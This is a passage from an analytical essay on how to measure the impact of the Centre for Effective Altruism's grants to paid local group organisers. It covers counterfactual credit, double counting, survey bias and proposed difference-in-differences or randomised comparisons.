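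CEA may well have been right that most of the impact came from the grants, since few organisers could work full-time without a salary, but that doesn't show the support was poor value. For example, if the grants produced 90% of the impact with 95% of the budget, and the support produced 10% with 5%, the support would achieve about twice as much per dollar. CEA's stronger reason for cutting the support was that it took a lot of time from a small team that might have done more good elsewhere. An outsider can't judge that without knowing how much time the support took and what the team would do instead.

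The importance of leaders could also be a reason to keep supporting them. CEA expected withdrawing the support to make it somewhat harder to recruit and retain good organisers, though it did not know by how much. Some grantees had asked for more guidance. A commenter called pete wondered whether CEA was biased towards what it could measure, because encouraging leaders and holding them to their plans helps a group a lot but is hard to scale. Pete expected the groups to become worse and grow more slowly, but admitted not knowing what else the team could do with its time.

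CEA still thought a scalable model might be possible, especially for city groups. It had considered setting up a group itself to test such a model, but did not expect to do so soon.

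## How much of a member's change can be credited to a local group?

In its 2020 review, the Centre for Effective Altruism gave two examples of university groups that it thought a paid organiser had improved. At Brown, Emma Abele used her grant to run an introductory course and a more advanced one, and to talk to students individually about their careers. Within a year, her count of highly engaged members rose from none to 37, which was a lot for one group. On a different measure, organisers of roughly 250 groups reported about 1,230 people that year who had engaged with at least 30 hours of content through group activities, or about five per group.

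Stanford's group was already active before its grant, but its volunteer leaders had limited time, and one of their main activities was discussing an introductory book about EA. By the end of 2020 the group had a committee of 13 and programmes on AI safety and biosecurity, and 195 people had taken part in its introductory courses that year. CEA thought Kuhan, the organiser it paid, was directly responsible for much of this. But it also credited support from other people committed to EA, the arrival of several graduate students who were also committed to EA, and the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, a research programme that began at about the same time as the grant.

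Brown is the clearer case, because a group with no highly engaged members cannot already have been growing very fast. CEA also named no other causes there, although it said in general that the grants were not the only factor. But CEA was giving Brown's leaders regular support calls as part of a six-group test of a new version of the introductory course. It had also helped Kuhan, through two retreats for organisers in 2019. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from CEA's advice and training instead of the salaries. CEA decided in 2026 that the salaries mattered far more, but the results from these two groups can't confirm that, because each group received both kinds of help.

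### Members who would have become involved anyway

Students who apply for a course on EA are usually somewhat interested already. Suppose seven of Brown's 37 highly engaged members were already that engaged before their first meeting, and ten more would have become so within the year through podcasts and friends. The group would then be responsible for 20. If only two were already highly engaged and three more would have become so without the group, it would be responsible for 32, even though the count would rise from none to 37 in both cases.

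Hiring an organiser can also affect how many members are counted. An organiser who spends an hour discussing a student's career learns what she has read and plans to do. A busy volunteer who sees her at a monthly social may not, and might leave her out. Part of any rise in the count after a grant could come from the organiser knowing the members better.

Even when a member's change is real, the group may only have made it happen sooner. In an April 2022 discussion of CEA's spending on student groups, under the EA Forum post *FTX/CEA—show us your numbers!*, one commenter pointed out that career changes credited to groups are often just "a speedup". If a student would have discovered EA two years later and made the same change then, the group has added about two years of useful work to a career that may last 40.

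Some groups try to allow for what their members would have done anyway. EA Netherlands reduced the value of its members' pledges from $2.9 million to $436,000, claiming credit for only about 15% of the total. This is much better than claiming all of it, but the result still depends on a guess about what people would have given without the group. It also doesn't account for the pledges that a volunteer-run EA Netherlands would have produced without CEA's grant.

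### When several organisations count the same person

A group retreat, technical workshops and coaching from 80,000 Hours had all helped X, the strong case in CEA's survey, so the organisers of each could reasonably report X as a success. At Stanford, group members helped develop the research initiative's summer fellowship, so the group and the initiative could both count the 20 people it accepted from more than 250 applicants.

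This can make a movement look cheaper than it is. Suppose a local group, a careers charity and a conference each spend $40,000 and together help ten people into important jobs. Each of the three was essential for eight of the ten, so each can truthfully report helping eight people at $5,000 per person. But a donor who adds up the reports will count 24 people, when there are only ten, and they cost $12,000 each. If the donor uses that total to decide whether to fund all three again, he will overestimate how many more people they will help.

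One remedy is to divide the credit. The commenter who mentioned speedups considered a case in which $5,000 spent on group dinners had a 2% chance of causing one career change. He thought CEA, the organisers and the student were all irreplaceable, so he gave each a third of the credit. This is their *Shapley value*, which is the average of what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. Nothing happens until all three have joined, so the last to join adds all the value, and each is last in a third of the possible orders. CEA's cost per career change is then $5,000 ÷ (0.02 × ⅓) = $750,000.

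Without the division, the figure would be $250,000. That is the better guide to whether CEA should pay for the dinners if the organisers and the student will turn up whatever CEA does. The 2% was only an assumption, and neither figure is much use if it is wrong.

### How well do people know what influenced them?

CEA relied on members to say how much their groups had affected them. A survey by Open Philanthropy gives some idea of how far to trust such answers. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people what had most increased the good they could expect to do. It invited 242 people, mostly ones its staff and advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers in longtermist work, and 217 replied. It offered each invitee $200 to complete the survey, which probably took about three hours.

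Respondents first named their four most important influences in their own words. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, writers, groups and websites, rated each one, and chose the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy found that local groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered without the list. With the list, local groups came fourth or seventh. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted their earlier answers by choosing something from the list over an influence they had put in their top four.

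The list may have reminded people of things they had forgotten. It may also have led them to answer an easier question, such as whether they liked an organisation. CEA's member survey probably had a similar problem, because people answered it as members of a particular group, and many would have known and liked its organiser.

Faulty memory could also make a group look less important than it was. In discussing a different question, Open Philanthropy warned that people may remember their past beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. For example, a member who now thinks she always cared about malaria may forget that she first heard about the cause at a group dinner.

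Open Philanthropy knew who had not replied, and noticed no strong pattern among the 25. CEA did not publish how many people it had invited, so the missing answers could matter much more. Suppose it invited 300 members and 155 did not reply. The reported 59% would then be compatible with a true proportion anywhere from 29% (86 out of 300), if none of the 155 had taken significant action, to 80%, if all of them had.

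Credit is also hard to assign because members take time to change. Open Philanthropy estimated that people often took two to four years from first hearing of EA to becoming engaged enough for its advisers to recommend them, while CEA's first grants lasted about one year. A student who discovered EA through a new organiser would often achieve little of note until after the grant ended, and some of the year's successes would come from members whom volunteers had recruited long before.

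### What surveys say about groups

Despite these problems, Open Philanthropy's survey is good evidence that local groups were important to many of the people it asked. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group, and together they mentioned 66 groups. Open Philanthropy gave a group one point each time a respondent said it had slightly helped, three points if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot, and deducted the same amounts for hindrance. In a weighted version, it multiplied the points by a rough estimate of the value of the respondent's career.

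| Groups | Share of all groups' points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| The ten with the most points | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The concentration supports CEA's belief that a few groups achieve much more than the rest. But the groups at those four universities were also older than many others, and they recruit from students who would often have had influential careers anyway. The table doesn't show how much of the concentration is due to these advantages and how much to good organising.

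The survey is even weaker evidence about the grants. Eli Rose thought, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, that most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018, but CEA announced the grants only in February 2018. Most of the credit went to university groups, which the programme stopped funding in 2022. The survey also mostly recorded success stories, so it included few people whom a group had put off.

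A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups that influenced them, and some said that this responsibility had drawn them further into EA. A paid organiser could reduce this benefit by taking over the volunteers' work, or increase it by recruiting a committee, as Stanford's group did with 13 people.

Before the programme existed, Rethink Charity's *2017 LEAN Impact Assessment* found that most members it surveyed considered their group a large or very large factor in their engagement with EA. Similar answers from members of a funded group would be evidence that local groups make a difference, but not that the grant does, since members of volunteer-run groups were already giving those answers.

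Broader surveys of the movement also show that groups matter, though they are not the most common influence. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 25.6% of respondents named EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good, compared with 38.7% for personal contacts, 37.1% for the 80,000 Hours website and 32.1% for GiveWell. Respondents named an average of about 1.76 of the six most popular answers, which also included books and the 80,000 Hours podcast, so several organisations can count the same person.

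In the *EA Survey 2022*, highly engaged respondents were more likely than less engaged ones to have first heard of EA through a local or university group. Groups may deepen people's commitment, or the people who go to meetings may have been keener from the start. In a more recent talk, *Rekindling the Fire*, which she gave as CEA's head of groups, Jessica McCurdy cited an unreleased Open Philanthropy survey in which respondents mentioned university groups more than any other effort to build the movement. City and national groups, the kind CEA still funds, were also in the top ten.

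Dalton thought Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey was strong enough evidence that supporting groups was worthwhile. The anonymous critic of 2022 agreed that it showed groups were valuable, at least for longtermism. But the survey did not show why some groups did better than others. The university's prestige, the group's age or a paid organiser could each be the reason. The critic thought CEA's support was probably valuable too, but that nobody knew much about which parts worked.

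According to Gledhill, CEA did not know how many people would have become involved without the groups. It had some measure of how deeply people were engaged, but it also lacked a good way to estimate how far that engagement led to the results it wanted in the world.

Gledhill thought nobody could predict those results reliably, and that trying could do harm because scoring each person's likely impact would create a hierarchy and an unhealthy community. The critic agreed that tracing engagement through to final outcomes would be overkill. But CEA had tried something close to it two years earlier, when it graded 86 members partly by the expected value of what they had done. Open Philanthropy had given every respondent a number, found this "weird and risky", and kept the numbers private. If Gledhill was right, the strong, moderate and weak cases are much less reliable than a count of engaged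 members, although that count cannot show whether any of those members did much good.

### Comparing groups with and without a paid organiser

In the April 2022 discussion, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suggested estimating what would have happened without a paid organiser by comparing groups' results in the years before and after they gained one. These results could include donations and the number of members who took EA jobs. One version of this method, a *difference-in-differences* analysis, also looks at similar groups that did not gain a paid organiser. He had long been bothered that EA had little strong evidence of what worked after about 13 years of community building.

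Suppose one group receives a grant and a similar group does not:

| | Engaged members before | Engaged members a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded group | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| Unfunded group | 5 | 11 | +6 |

The funded group gained ten members, but the unfunded group also gained six, perhaps because a popular book came out that year. Subtracting those six gives an estimate of four new members due to the grant, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give ten.

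The estimate of four extra members is correct only if the funded group would also have gained six members without the grant. This is doubtful because CEA looked for strong organisers when choosing groups, and a strong organiser might have taken her group from 5 to 13 members as a volunteer. In that case, the grant would have added only two members.

Choosing places with many engaged people creates a different bias. If a group of 50 and a group of 10 both grow by 20%, the larger gains ten members and the smaller gains two. If CEA funds only the larger group, the method will credit the grant with eight members even if it achieved nothing. Comparing percentage growth would remove this bias in the example, but large and small groups may grow at different rates.

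According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the number of people who came to at least one event fell by about 15% across all groups in 2020, from roughly 14,500 to 12,300, probably because of the pandemic. But at the university groups CEA was focusing on, it rose by 25%, from about 2,000 to 2,500. Some of that rise may have been due to grants, but comparing a funded group at a top university with an average group risks crediting the grant with advantages that the university had anyway.

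The estimate could also be too low. If the funded group's volunteers were about to give up, the group might have had no members left by the end of the year without the grant, which would then deserve credit for all 15. A grant can also help the comparison group. Stanford's introductory courses included leaders from Berkeley and UCLA. If those leaders improved their own groups as a result, comparing Stanford with UCLA would understate the good that Stanford's grant did.

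There were enough groups to attempt a comparison. Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of groups covered 222, about 95% of those known. But a commenter who had worked on the survey said that it had run only three times since 2017 and that its measures had changed between rounds. He thought the team could have done the analysis if the surveys had been more frequent and the measures had stayed the same.

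O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also suggested a fairer test for new grants. CEA could take the 30 to 40 universities where it most wanted paid organisers, randomly choose half to start in 2022–23, and let the others start a year later. Random choice would stop the best organisers from all ending up in the same half. He acknowledged that this would delay outreach that was probably valuable, but thought the knowledge would be worth the delay.

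The trial would have been small, with 15 groups on each side, so a single group like Brown, with 37 new members, would have raised its side's average by about 2.5. A head start of one year would also have been too short to show much about careers if people take two to four years to become prominent. But the trial could still have given CEA much better evidence than the Brown and Stanford stories on whether paid organisers produce more engaged members.

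### Case studies, experiments and the groups' independence

Dalton preferred to learn from case studies, interviews and feedback. In the discussion *Re: CEA should publish what it has learned about group support work*, the critic quoted his comparison of CEA to a young company that is still working out what its customers want. Such a company talks to its users and leaves careful experiments until later. Dalton thought that experiments were more useful in less complicated situations with clear outcomes to measure.

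The critic replied that CEA had been supporting groups for at least six years and should be well past that stage. According to the critic, CEA had been saying for years that results took too long to arrive and that it had too few staff to experiment, and it had few concrete lessons to show for its looser approach. The critic accepted that having several outcomes made measurement harder, but said CEA could still measure each of them as well as possible. The critic also quoted Peter Wildeford, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the main funders of groups, who thought movement building looked too much like "spray and pray". The critic inferred that whatever CEA had told Wildeford privately had not convinced him.

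The critic has the stronger argument about the grants. Interviews are a good way to find out how a group helped someone, and might have revealed, for example, that Brown's career calls mattered more than its courses. But a member can't report what would have happened to the group if its organiser had stayed unpaid. CEA could at least have looked for evidence of that in the records of similar groups.

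Gledhill wanted successful groups to test whether others could copy their methods, and the critic suggested choosing at random which groups would copy them. Gledhill liked the idea of a control group but said the main difficulty was getting groups to want to take part. CEA was careful to preserve groups' autonomy, partly because their choices were one of its few sources of feedback. If groups joined a programme when their funding didn't depend on it, they presumably found it useful. CEA would lose that feedback if it assigned groups to experiments.

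The critic accepted that this feedback was worth more than the proposed experiment, but still wanted CEA to experiment with groups that volunteered. Gledhill agreed entirely. For instance, CEA could invite groups to apply for a mentoring scheme with too few places for everyone, then choose among the applicants by lottery. Nobody would have to join, and CEA would still see which programmes groups wanted.

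His concern also has little bearing on O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's original suggestion, because comparing past results from before and after a grant would not require any group to change what it did. The critic had asked Gledhill whether CEA's own assessments of what worked used any such comparison, even an imperfect one. Gledhill did not answer that question, though he answered the critic's other points.
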